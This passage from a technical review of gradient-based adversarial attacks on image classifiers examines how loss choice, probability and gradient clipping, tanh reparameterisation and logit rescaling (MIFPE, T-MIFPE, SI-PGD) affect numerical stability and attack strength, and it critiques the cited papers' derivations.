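| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

The probability margin was the strongest loss on all 29 models. Its lead was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on ImageNet, where the logit margin leaves out 998 of the 1,000 classes. Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models.

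The gradient shows how the loss uses the other classes. Write g = p_y − p_r for the correct class's lead in probability. The derivatives with respect to the logits are

- p_r(1 + g) for the rival,
- p_i · g for every other wrong class,
- −p_y(1 − g) for the correct class.

The weight of any other wrong class, relative to the rival's, is what it would be in cross-entropy multiplied by g/(1 + g). This factor is about 1/2 when the model is confident and falls to zero at the decision boundary. The gradient therefore starts out spread over every class, much as in cross-entropy, and narrows to the top two as the attack approaches the boundary. Xie and colleagues describe the same gradient as a mixture of untargeted and targeted cross-entropy, weighted by p_y and p_r. The exact balance matters little, since multiplying p_r in the loss by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the accuracy of six models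 by at most about 0.6 points.

This would also explain why Gao and colleagues found no benefit. They already ran a separate attack for each target, so they had less to gain from a loss that keeps several classes as possible targets.

The softmax did no visible harm because these models are not very confident. Most of the CIFAR-10 models that Schwinn and colleagues examined had an average confidence of about 0.67, far from saturation. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, which discards the small factors that remain. Carlini and Wagner's raw-probability losses had neither advantage. Their network was almost always highly confident, which made the gradient tiny, and their attack had to balance that gradient against a distance term.

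On a saturated model, the probability margin should fail much as cross-entropy does, first losing the correct class's half of the gradient and then the rest. All 29 models came from the top of the ranking, so the comparison didn't test the loss on the kind of saturated model that made logit margins necessary.

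## Which kinds of clipping and change of variables help?

An attack can clip the probability inside the logarithm, the gradient after the backward pass, or the pixels of the image. Clipping a probability prevents an infinite loss, but it can make the gradient exactly zero. Clipping a gradient limits the size of the step but can't repair a zero or a NaN. Clipping pixels, or computing them from a new variable through a function whose output stays in the valid range, keeps the image valid but doesn't fix the loss's numerical problems. When the model classifies an image correctly with high confidence, changing the loss to log(1 − p_y) works better than any of these, if the program computes it from the logits.

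### A floor under the probability

Code that receives probabilities instead of logits often protects the logarithm with a small constant ε (not the perturbation budget). A hard floor replaces p with max(p, ε), and a soft floor replaces it with p + ε. With ε = 10^−7, either floor limits the loss −log p to about 16.1.

Below the hard floor the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. For the soft floor, the derivative with respect to p is −1/(p + ε). Multiplying it by the softmax derivative p(1 − p) gives the gradient on the logit z of that class:

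∂(−log(p + ε))/∂z = −(1 − p) · p/(p + ε)

The gradient of −log(p + ε) is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p/(p + ε). This factor is close to 1 when p is far above ε, 1/2 when p = ε, and roughly p/ε when p is far below ε.

| Loss | Value at p = 10^−10 | Gradient on that class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| −log p | 23.03 | −1 |
| −log max(p, 10^−7) | 16.12 | 0 |
| −log(p + 10^−7) | 16.12 | −0.001 |

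If p is the correct-class probability p_y, an untargeted attack has already succeeded by the time the hard floor removes the gradient, so losing the gradient does little harm. The floor caps the loss at 16.1, and an image that the model still classifies correctly can't reach that cap unless there are about ten million classes.

If p is the probability p_t of a target label, a value below the floor means the attack has not begun to succeed. The hard floor gives every pixel a gradient of zero, so PGD stays at its starting image. A random start helps only if it raises p_t a thousandfold. The soft floor leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged, so a sign step works normally. An attack that weighs the loss against a distance term has more trouble, because the loss needs about 1,000 times more weight at the start than once p_t is well above ε.

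The soft floor also keeps 1/p from overflowing in a program that computes softmax and the logarithm separately, since 1/(p + ε) is at most 10^7. In float32, the gradient then stays nonzero until p_t underflows, at a logit gap of about 104. In float16, ε must be much larger, above about 1.5 × 10^−5, to keep 1/ε from overflowing.

Some libraries clip probabilities at both ends. Keras, a neural-network interface for TensorFlow, limits the probabilities in its binary cross-entropy to the range from 10^−7 to 1 − 10^−7 unless the caller passes logits. In an example in the documentation of TensorFlow's *categorical_crossentropy*, a perfect prediction has a loss of 1.19 × 10^−7 instead of 0. A clip at 1 − 10^−7 would produce this loss, because float32 rounds that limit to 1 − 1.19 × 10^−7.

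The upper limit harms untargeted attacks at their start. Once the correct class leads by about 16 logits, p_y exceeds the limit and the whole gradient is zero. Without the clip, the wrong class's half of the gradient would stay nonzero until it underflowed at a gap of about 104.

PyTorch's *BCELoss*, a loss for binary outputs, limits the logarithm to at least −100 instead of limiting the probability. According to its documentation, an infinite logarithm could be multiplied by a zero label, giving 0 · ∞, and would also put an infinite term in the gradient. A logarithm of −100 corresponds to p = 3.7 × 10^−44, close to the smallest float32 number, so for a positive label the limit matters mainly when p has already rounded to zero. For a negative label the loss uses log(1 − p), and 1 − p rounds to zero at a logit of only about 17. In both cases the loss becomes 100, but the sigmoid's computed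 derivative, p(1 − p), is zero, so the attack gets a zero gradient instead of a NaN and still can't move.

A fused log-softmax needs no floor. If the attacker has only probabilities, a soft floor ε is safer than a hard one, and ε should be as small as possible without 1/ε overflowing in the number format used.

### Limiting the gradient

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient g that is longer than a chosen limit c and leaves shorter ones alone. The formula behind TensorFlow's *tf.clip_by_global_norm* is

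g · c / max(‖g‖, c)

Normalisation divides every gradient by its length, so it also lengthens short ones. The next table compares clipping and normalisation with the sign step, using float32 and a clipping limit of 1.

| Gradient | Clipped | Normalised | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 40) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
| (3 × 10^−12, 4 × 10^−12) | unchanged | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (NaN, NaN) | (0, 0) |
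| (3 × 10^20, 4 × 10^20) | (NaN, NaN) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (∞, 1) | (NaN, NaN) | (NaN, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (NaN, 1) | (NaN, NaN) | (NaN, NaN) | (NaN, 1) |

In the fourth row the gradient is finite, but the squares of its entries overflow, so the computed length is infinite. TensorFlow then sets every entry to NaN "to signal that an error occurred". PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* raises an error for an infinite or undefined length only if the caller requests it. Otherwise it multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so a usable gradient is lost without warning. A sign step would still work on this gradient. The last column follows NumPy's sign function.

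Both clipping functions were built for training, and they compute a single gradient length over everything they receive. If an attacker passes a whole batch of images, one image with a very long gradient shrinks the steps of all the others, and one NaN can turn every gradient in the batch into NaN. An attack should compute the length separately for each image.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that neither a large multiplier nor a sign step can restore a gradient that has become zero. They say the gradient is lost at about 10^−8 in single precision, but this threshold is too high, because float32 can store an entry of 10^−8, or even 10^−40, with its sign intact. Adding an entry of about 10^−8 to a pixel value close to 1 has no effect, but a sign step or normalisation does solve that problem.

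*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a case where the gradients really were zero. The study trained undefended networks to distinguish filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. For one residual network, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left that network's accuracy at 100%, even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. The same attack on the difference between the two logits lowered accuracy to 0%.

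*Busting the Paper Ballot* also works through two filled marks from a harder set. One has logits of 49.2 and −48.6 and a zero gradient. The other has logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which give the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10^−16. Its gradient is nonzero, so a sign step can use it, but clipping probabilities at 1 − 10^−7 would have made it zero. The paper attributes the first mark's zero gradient to the limits of 32-bit arithmetic, but the wrong class's probability there is 3.4 × 10^−43, which float32 can hold as a subnormal number. The zero therefore also requires hardware or software that discards subnormals, or some further loss of precision.

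When the gradient is intact, normalising it preserves its direction, while taking its sign usually does not. A sign step turns (1, 0.01) into (1, 1), which is about 44 degrees away from the gradient. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that with two pixels a sign step has only eight possible directions. This loss of direction is reasonable under an ℓ∞ budget, because the step uses the full allowance on every pixel. Under a budget that limits Euclidean length, a sign step wastes some of that length on pixels that hardly affect the loss.

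Experiments support this, though the choice of distance measure influences the results. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the iterative sign attack needed the most iterations on ImageNet when every attack had the same amount of perturbation. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared single sign steps with single normalised-gradient steps and found that the normalised gradients transferred better to other networks at the same root-mean-square distortion. That measure is a rescaled Euclidean length, for which the normalised gradient is the best step on a linear loss.

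### Replacing −log p_y with log(1 − p_y)

For their untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues did not raise −log p_y. They raised log(1 − p_y), the logarithm of the total probability of all the wrong classes. Its derivative with respect to p_y is −1/(1 − p_y), and the softmax derivatives turn this into

∂log(1 − p_y)/∂z_y = −p_y

∂log(1 − p_y)/∂z_i = p_y · p_i/(1 − p_y) for i ≠ y

With the same weights as before, w_i = p_i/(1 − p_y) and w_y = 0, the gradient is p_y · (w − e_y), and the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p_y) · (w − e_y). The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

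As p_y approaches 0, log(1 − p_y) and its gradient approach zero. As p_y approaches 1, the loss falls without bound and its gradient reaches full size. This suits an untargeted attack, because the gradient is strong before the attack succeeds and fades afterwards. With two classes and a logit lead of 20 for the correct one, the logit gradient is (−1, 1), compared with (−2 × 10^−9, 2 × 10^−9) for cross-entropy. A targeted attack that lowered log(1 − p_t) would have a weak gradient before success and a strong one afterwards. At p_t = 10^−10, the gradient would be about 10^−10. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary cross-entropy for their targeted attacks.

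The way the program computes log(1 − p_y) is critical. Past a lead of about 17, where float32 rounds p_y to 1, code that subtracts the stored p_y from 1 takes log 0, and the backward pass produces NaN. Cross-entropy would at least have kept the wrong class's half of the gradient there, so the careless version of log(1 − p_y) is worse than the loss it replaces. The logits give a safe formula:

log(1 − p_y) = log Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

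The program subtracts the largest logit in each sum before taking exponentials. The gradient entry for a wrong class is w_i − p_i. This difference loses accuracy only when p_y is tiny, which happens after the attack has succeeded.

Liu and colleagues ran 100 steps of Adam on this objective against five ImageNet networks, with 100 images that all five classified correctly. Every attack fooled the network it was built on. However, they allowed a large distortion, about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and did not test cross-entropy for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the change of loss helped. They cite Carlini and Wagner as evidence that the objective is effective, but none of the seven formulas Carlini and Wagner compared has this form.

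Adding the two losses removes the fading at both ends:

−log p_y + log(1 − p_y) = log Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) − z_y

The factors 1 − p_y and p_y add up to 1, so the gradient is w − e_y at every level of confidence. This loss is a smooth version of the logit margin that replaces the largest wrong logit with a log-sum-exp over all the wrong logits. In exact arithmetic, a sign step on any of these three smooth losses moves the image in the same direction. The change therefore fixes rounding errors on confident images, but it can't find adversarial inputs that cross-entropy misses because of its gradient direction.

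### Keeping pixels in range

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then clips each pixel to the allowed range. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the image but not the optimiser's running totals, which still reflect the unclipped step.

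The second method leaves the perturbation δ free and clips inside the objective, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1)). If a step takes a pixel to 1.3, small changes to δ at that pixel no longer affect f, so the gradient of f there is zero and can't bring the pixel back, even if making it darker would help the attack. A distance term on the unclipped δ still pulls it back, which may explain why this method did not fail outright in their tests.

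The third method optimises a new variable w for each pixel, which can take any value:

x = ½(tanh w + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x always lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distortion on MNIST for Carlini and Wagner's best objective, the logit margin. All the attacks succeeded, so lower distortion is better.

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
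| Projection | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective needed 12% to 24% more distortion than the change of variables. Projection did slightly better than the change of variables for random and hard targets, even though these runs used Adam, which has momentum. Carlini and Wagner chose the change of variables for their ℓ2 attack, although the choice between it and projection made little difference in these results.

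None of the three methods restricts pixels to the 256 values an image file can store. Carlini and Wagner round the finished image and, if rounding undoes the attack, change one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

### What tanh does to black and white pixels

The derivative of tanh w is 1 − tanh² w, so the chain rule multiplies each pixel's gradient by

dx/dw = ½(1 − tanh² w) = 2x(1 − x)

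The second form follows from tanh w = 2x − 1. The factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 at x = 0.01, and zero for pure black or white. The starting value of w comes from the inverse,

w = artanh(2x − 1) = ½ log(x/(1 − x))

which is −∞ at x = 0 and +∞ at x = 1. The repair for the pixel range thus contains a logarithm with the same weakness as the attack loss.

Programs avoid the infinity by slightly changing a scale factor. Carlini and Wagner scale tanh by slightly more than ½, so that black and white correspond to finite values of w. *ManiGen* (2020), a black-box attack, multiplies 2x − 1 by 0.99999 before inverting it. (The arctan in the paper must be a mistake for artanh, since arctan(1) is finite.) Other code uses 0.999999. A constant of 0.99999999 would fail in float32, which rounds it to 1.

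The constant makes w finite, but the pixel still starts where the tanh curve is almost flat. With 0.999999, a black pixel starts at w = −7.25, where the derivative of x with respect to w is 10^−6. Plain gradient descent applies this factor twice, once in the gradient for w and again when the change in w becomes a change in x, so the pixel moves 10^−12 times as far as it would if x were updated directly. Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradient, but w still has to move just as far. At a learning rate of 0.01, brightening a black pixel by 0.031 takes more than 500 steps, while brightening a mid-grey one by the same amount takes about 6. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps, which is enough, but in an attack with 100 steps a black pixel would stay practically black.

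The flat spot also returns in float32, because the computed derivative of tanh is zero once |w| exceeds about 9. Carlini and Wagner's claim that the change of variables eliminates the problem of getting stuck in extreme regions therefore holds only in exact arithmetic.

Other S-shaped functions have the same problem. *Daedalus* (2019), an attack on object detectors, uses tanh instead of the sigmoid because tanh generally gives larger gradients. But ½(tanh w + 1) equals the sigmoid of 2w, so switching to tanh only doubles the scale of w, which makes the slope at any given pixel value exactly twice as large.

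A change of variables can also enforce an ℓ∞ budget. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup* (2024) computes the lowest and highest change that the budget and the pixel range allow, and uses tanh to move between them. A mid-grey pixel then starts in the middle of its interval, where the slope is greatest, but a pure black one still starts at the edge. The paper makes this change because clipping can trap the attack in a flat region, which applies when the gradient passes back through the clip. Standard PGD clips after the step, so its next gradient can still move the pixel inwards. Tanh also flattens near the limits of the budget, where strong ℓ∞ perturbations usually put most pixels.

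### The constraint and the loss are separate

The change of variables enforces the input constraint but doesn't stabilize the logarithm. The gradient with respect to the new variable is the input gradient multiplied by 2x(1 − x) for each pixel. If the loss has already produced a zero or NaN gradient, this multiplication can't restore it.

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) treats the logit margin and the tanh change of variables as separate parts. Its network outputs a codeword for each class instead of one logit per class, so the logit margin does not apply. Saito and Roy replace the margin with a difference between distances to codewords and keep the tanh variable.

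Carlini and Wagner's results for weaker losses support the same conclusion. When the loss was the margin between raw probabilities and the target class was random, the attack succeeded on 44% of images with the change of variables, 63% with clipping inside the objective and 74% with projection. The change of variables may have done worst because MNIST images are mostly black, so the tanh factor shrinks gradients that the softmax has already made tiny.

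## Does rescaling the logits help because it reduces rounding error?

Reducing rounding error is only part of the reason rescaling helps. On models whose logit gaps are in the hundreds or thousands, rescaling stops the gradient from underflowing, and the attack starts to work. Most adversarially trained models have gaps far too small to cause underflow, yet rescaling still lowers their measured robust accuracy by two or three points. This is most likely because rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which would affect the attack even in exact arithmetic.

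### The MIFPE loss

Yu and Xu named their loss MIFPE, for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors". It is cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

L = CE(T · z/Δ, y)

Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and T is the gap that remains after rescaling. Yu and Xu set T to about 1. The program recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. Treating Δ as a constant matters most with two classes, where the rescaled logits always differ by exactly T. If the program also differentiated through Δ, the loss would be constant and its gradient zero.

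In the four-class example used for DLR, with logits 5, 2, 0 and −1 and the first class correct, Δ is 3. The rescaled logits are 1.67, 0.67, 0 and −0.33, and softmax gives 0.59, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.08. The gradient with respect to the rescaled logits is (−0.41, 0.22, 0.11, 0.08). If the original logits were 1,000 times larger, plain cross-entropy would underflow, but Δ would be 3,000, so the rescaled logits and the sign step would stay the same.

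Rescaling changes the balance between the wrong classes even for the original logits, where nothing underflows. The three wrong classes supply 84%, 11% and 4% of the upward push in plain cross-entropy, compared with 53%, 27% and 20% in MIFPE.

This loss is a poor measure of the attack's progress. If the runner-up's logit in the example rises from 2 to 4.9, the image is much closer to the decision boundary, but the loss falls from 0.53 to 0.31, because dividing by a smaller Δ makes the other two classes' terms in the sum negligible. This does not harm PGD with a preset step size, but it could make Auto-PGD shorten its steps too early, because Auto-PGD does so when the loss stops rising. In tests by Xie and colleagues, MIFPE was weaker with Auto-PGD than with ordinary PGD on 16 of 18 CIFAR models, while the probability margin was stronger with Auto-PGD on 16 of them.

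### T-MIFPE: a new T at every step

Yu and colleagues objected in 2025 that T = 1 was an empirical choice. Their version, T-MIFPE, computes T from the current logits before each step, using a formula that depends on the attack and on whether it has succeeded yet.

| Attack | State of the image | T |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Still classified correctly | Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S) |
| Untargeted | Misclassified | max(1, λΔ/(z_(1) − z_y)) |
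| Targeted | Not yet at the target | max(1, λΔ/(z_(1) − z_t)) |
| Targeted | At the target | Δ · B(B − 1)/(−S) |

Here z_(1) is the largest logit and λ is the underflow threshold, about 103 in float32. With c = T/Δ for the scale factor, the two sums are

B = Σ_j exp(c(z_j − z_(1)))

S = Σ_j (z_j − z_(1)) · exp(c(z_j − z_(1)))

The middle two rows raise T until the exponential of the true or target class almost underflows, which makes cross-entropy close to a plain logit margin. In the four-class example, with the third class as the target, T is about 62 and the logits are multiplied by about 21. The leading class then outweighs the runner-up by a factor of e^62, so the gradient raises the target logit and lowers the leading one, with effectively no contribution from the others. The target's scaled gap is then 103, at which a program that computes softmax and the logarithm separately returns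 NaN. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no targeted attacks, so no experiment supports the last two rows.

### The measured gains

Both studies ran 100 steps of PGD with momentum and compared the results with RobustBench's figures, which come from an ensemble using at least 4,900 steps. They also included GAMA-PGD, a 2020 attack that raises a margin between probabilities and, in its early steps, rewards any change in the prediction. The table gives robust accuracy for selected models, all under an ℓ∞ budget except the one marked ℓ2.

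| Model | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | DLR | GAMA-PGD | MIFPE, 2023 | MIFPE, 2025 | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 79.69 | 40.06 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.38 | 53.22 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| YOPO, CIFAR-10 | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.30 | 45.19 | 45.08 | 45.08 | 44.83 |
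| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-100 | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.44 | 29.35 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |
| Robustness library, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.72 | 29.60 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |
| Robust optimization, MNIST | 93.06 | 93.19 | 93.63 | 93.39 | 92.88 | 93.08 | 93.07 | 90.85 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 74.77 | 73.88 | 73.89 | 79.38 | 73.67 | 73.67 | 73.66 | 73.66 |

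In 2023, MIFPE gave the lowest accuracy of the five 100-step attacks on all 40 models. Among CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, it beat cross-entropy by an average of 2.8 points on the 18 other than the neural-level-sets model. GAMA-PGD failed on the neural-level-sets model, as expected of a loss that still relies on softmax probabilities.

Two smaller tables in the 2023 paper, one for TRADES and one for neural level sets, appear to have swapped captions. In the table labelled neural level sets, which lists the TRADES results, momentum and the shrinking step size together lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points with cross-entropy and 0.20 with MIFPE. The two-point difference between the losses therefore doesn't depend on momentum or the shrinking step size.

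In the 2025 runs, T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by an average of only about 0.03 percentage points over 30 models, or three images in 10,000, and never by more than 0.2 points. It was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet models. GAMA-PGD beat T-MIFPE on four models, although the paper describes consistent improvements over GAMA-PGD.

The 2025 study also replaced the linear step-size schedule with a cosine one, and this change mattered as much as the new T. Compared with the 2023 MIFPE results, T-MIFPE was stronger on 12 of the 29 shared models, weaker on 11 and equal on 6. The two papers report identical figures for the four older attacks, so those figures seem to come from the old schedule.

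### Problems with the derivation

For an image that the model still classifies correctly, Yu and colleagues bound the relative error of the gradient by

ε / ( c(1 − p_y) · |∇ₓ(z_(2) − z_(1))| )

where p_y comes from the rescaled logits and ε is a constant, 2^−23 for float32. The best T is then the one that maximises c(1 − p_y). With two classes, this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), and the answer is T ≈ 1.28.

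But rounding error scales with the size of the number. Float32 stores 10^−9 with an error of at most about 6 × 10^−17, not 10^−7. A fixed error does describe one operation, the subtraction of 1 from a p_y close to 1. The backward pass then multiplies both the result and its error by c, so c cancels from the relative error, leaving ε/(1 − p_y). This falls as T falls, so there is no best T above zero.

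The formula for T also doesn't give T directly, because B and S both contain c, which is T/Δ. In the derivation, B² − B + cS is called linear in T, but it contains exponentials of T. Finding T therefore means solving an equation, which for two classes is T = 1 + e^−T. In the four-class example the solution is about 1.16, and the shares of the three wrong classes become 56%, 26% and 18%, almost the same as at T = 1. It is therefore unsurprising that solving for T gains so little, whatever the reason that T near 1 works.

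### Higher precision does not reproduce the gain

If rounding caused cross-entropy's two-point deficit on the TRADES model, float64 should remove most of it, because its rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than float32's. But in Yu and Xu's precision test, ordinary PGD did about equally well in all three formats.

With the rescaled gap T fixed instead, the attack was strongest near T = 1 and weaker on both sides, in every format. Underflow explains the failure at large T. If rounding error caused the weakening as T approaches zero, the weakening should have nearly disappeared in float64, but it didn't.

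Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy for rounding error. A simpler interpretation is that rounding error did not limit the attack on this model. Their argument that it did rests on a similarity between two curves, the relative error of the gradient and the measured accuracy, which are both lowest near T = 1. They calculated the error for two classes in float16 but measured the accuracy on a ten-class model.

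The sizes of the logit gaps also suggest that rescaling helps for reasons other than reducing rounding error. The TRADES model's gaps are too small to cause underflow. On a model trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that builds logits from angles, the gaps stay below about 1, so nothing underflows even in float16. MIFPE still lowered that model's accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%, the largest drop it produced outside the neural-level-sets model.

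### Scaling changes the direction

Multiply all the logits by c, and the share of wrong class i in the cross-entropy gradient becomes

w_i = exp(c z_i) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(c z_j)

When the logits are multiplied by c, the ratio of the gradient weights on two wrong classes i and j is exp(c(z_i − z_j)). As c increases from near zero, the weights go from almost equal to almost entirely on the wrong class with the largest logit. With only two classes, the one wrong class always gets all the weight, so rescaling changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and in exact arithmetic a sign step is the same at every scale.

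Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* that large logits turn the cross-entropy gradient into that of the Carlini–Wagner margin, while very small logits turn it into a push away from the correct class with equal weight on all the others. They attacked an undefended ImageNet network with the logits scaled by different factors and recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes. Its average rank was 347 with the logits multiplied by 8, 753 with no scaling and nearly 1,000 with the logits divided by 8. The change between the last two is hard to attribute to saturation, which dividing the logits reduces. But rank measures how far an attack goes after it has succeeded, and the unscaled attack already fooled the model on every image, so the experiment doesn't show that scaling makes failed attacks succeed.

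A small calculation shows that it can. In the three-class example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, with logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁) and a start at (0, −1), the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which leaves the model correct. Suppose an attack is slightly to one side of it, at about (0.01, 0.8):

- The cross-entropy gradient points along (0.01, 1). That is closer to straight up than the perturbation itself, so the next steps bring the attack back to (0, 0.8), where it fails.
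- The logits are about (0.2, −0.01, 0.01), so MIFPE divides them by 0.19. Its gradient points along (0.053, 1), the attack drifts further to the side at every step, and the model soon predicts class 3.

Simply doubling the logits also makes the attack succeed. No rounding is involved in either case.

This could also explain a pattern that Yu and Xu attribute to rounding. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the correct class's lead fell quickly under cross-entropy but stayed just above zero, while under MIFPE it kept falling past zero. They suggest that rounding errors grow near the boundary. But the top two probabilities there are nearly equal and far from 0 and 1, which is where float32 softmax is most reliable. The two losses differ much more in how they weight the wrong classes. With logits of 2, 1.9, 1 and 0.5, cross-entropy gives the runner-up 60% of the weight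 and spreads the rest over the classes further behind. MIFPE multiplies these logits by 10, which gives the runner-up 99.99%.

MIFPE therefore spreads the gradient over more classes when the image is far from the boundary and over fewer when it is close. A constant factor can't do both, and results from Hitaj and colleagues fit this. Among the factors they tried, from 0.01 to 100, a factor of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, gave the strongest attack on both models they tested besides GAIRAT.

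In March 2023, *Logit Margin Matters* also proposed dividing the logits by Δ, but to produce targeted examples that transfer to other models. It attributes the benefit to reducing softmax saturation, not rounding error. With plain cross-entropy, the target's lead stalled at around 10 logits, well before float32 underflows. Dividing the logits by Δ, or by a constant of 5 or 20, kept the lead growing. With a flatter softmax, each step lowers many competing logits instead of one or two, so rescaling again changes the gradient's direction.

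A softmax that is too flat can also hinder an attack. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) studies models trained at high temperatures, whose wrong classes often have similar logits. The gradient then points towards all of them about equally, and the paper argues that this makes the best direction hard to find and so contributes to robustness. Some of that apparent robustness may instead reflect a weakness in the attack, because an attack with sharper logits would favour whichever wrong class is slightly ahead.

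The evidence suggests but doesn't prove that direction accounts for the whole gain on ordinary models. The gaps on those models are too small to cause underflow, and higher precision doesn't reproduce the gain.

### An independent comparison

Xie and colleagues also ran MIFPE on their 29 RobustBench models, along with an attack that alternates between several losses and does not use MIFPE's rescaling. The table gives average robust accuracies.

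| Dataset | Probability margin | Alternating losses | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.26 | 67.65 | 67.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.74 | 37.14 | 37.12 |
| ImageNet | 54.28 | 53.85 | 54.22 |

MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, so its advantage holds outside its designers' own experiments. But alternating the losses did just as well on CIFAR, so an attack that varies its direction can evidently get the same gain without controlling the gap. This again suggests that the gap's effect on rounding was not the important part.

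The exception is an ImageNet model on which MIFPE left 62.53% of images correctly classified, compared with 59.79% for the plain logit margin and 59.20% for the probability margin. Reduced rounding error wouldn't explain why MIFPE did worse, but the number of classes might. Suppose the runner-up is Δ behind the correct class and the other 998 classes are all 5Δ behind. At T = 1 the runner-up's exponential is 0.37, while the others add up to 6.7, so the runner-up gets only 5% of the gradient weight on the wrong classes. Plain cross-entropy with Δ = 3 would give it more than 99%. Xie and colleagues don't report this model's logits, so this explanation is a guess, but the example shows that T = 1 can have a very different effect with 1,000 classes than with ten.

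### Scale-invariant PGD

Another attack removes the scale in a different way. The last layer of a classifier usually computes each logit as the inner product of a feature vector and that class's weight vector, plus a bias. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, replace the logit with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and compute cross-entropy on

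s · cos θ_i

with s = 15. Multiplying the last layer by a constant doesn't change the angles, so it doesn't change the attack. When they multiplied a TRADES model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, the result of ordinary PGD varied widely and that of their attack, SI-PGD, stayed put.

They also offer a proof that the gradient can't vanish, but it applies to cosines without the factor s, which can differ by at most 2. With s = 15 the gap can reach 30, which is enough to underflow in float16 and to lose the correct class's half of the gradient in float32, though cosines rarely differ by the full 2 in practice.

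SI-PGD and MIFPE have not been compared directly, but five CIFAR-10 models appear in both papers. The table shows how many points lower robust accuracy was under each attack than under the older loss.

| Model | SI-PGD over cross-entropy | SI-PGD over margin | MIFPE over cross-entropy | MIFPE over margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.89 | 0.18 | 1.99 | 0.72 |
| Pre-training | 2.51 | 1.18 | 1.97 | 1.17 |
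| Unlabelled data | 2.71 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| MART, extra data | 4.17 | 0.44 | 4.72 | 1.15 |
| HYDRA | 2.71 | 0.41 | 2.15 | 0.83 |

Xu and colleagues used 20 steps and Yu and Xu used 100, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the two methods' gains over cross-entropy are similar, even though SI-PGD doesn't hold the gap at 1 and so can't be minimising rounding error in the way MIFPE is supposed to.

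The cosines in SI-PGD also discard the length of each weight vector and the biases, both of which affect the model's decision. SI-PGD can therefore favour a class that has a high cosine but that the model is unlikely to predict. A defender can exploit this. Xu and colleagues trained TRADES models with an extra cosine term, and with s = 60 in training, SI-PGD left accuracy at 58.47%, while attacking with the ordinary logit margin lowered it to 52.20%.

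### Separating the two causes

None of these studies varied rounding and direction independently, but two experiments would do so with fairly little compute. One is to run MIFPE and cross-entropy on a two-class model with moderate logit gaps. Their sign steps are identical in exact arithmetic, so any difference in robust accuracy would have to come from numerical error.

The other works with any number of classes. The gradient of the smooth margin log Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) − z_y has the same direction as that of cross-entropy but doesn't shrink when the model is confident. This loss could replace cross-entropy in the attack on the TRADES model. Accuracy should then fall from about 55% to about 53% if rounding causes the two-point deficit, but hardly change if the gradient's direction does.
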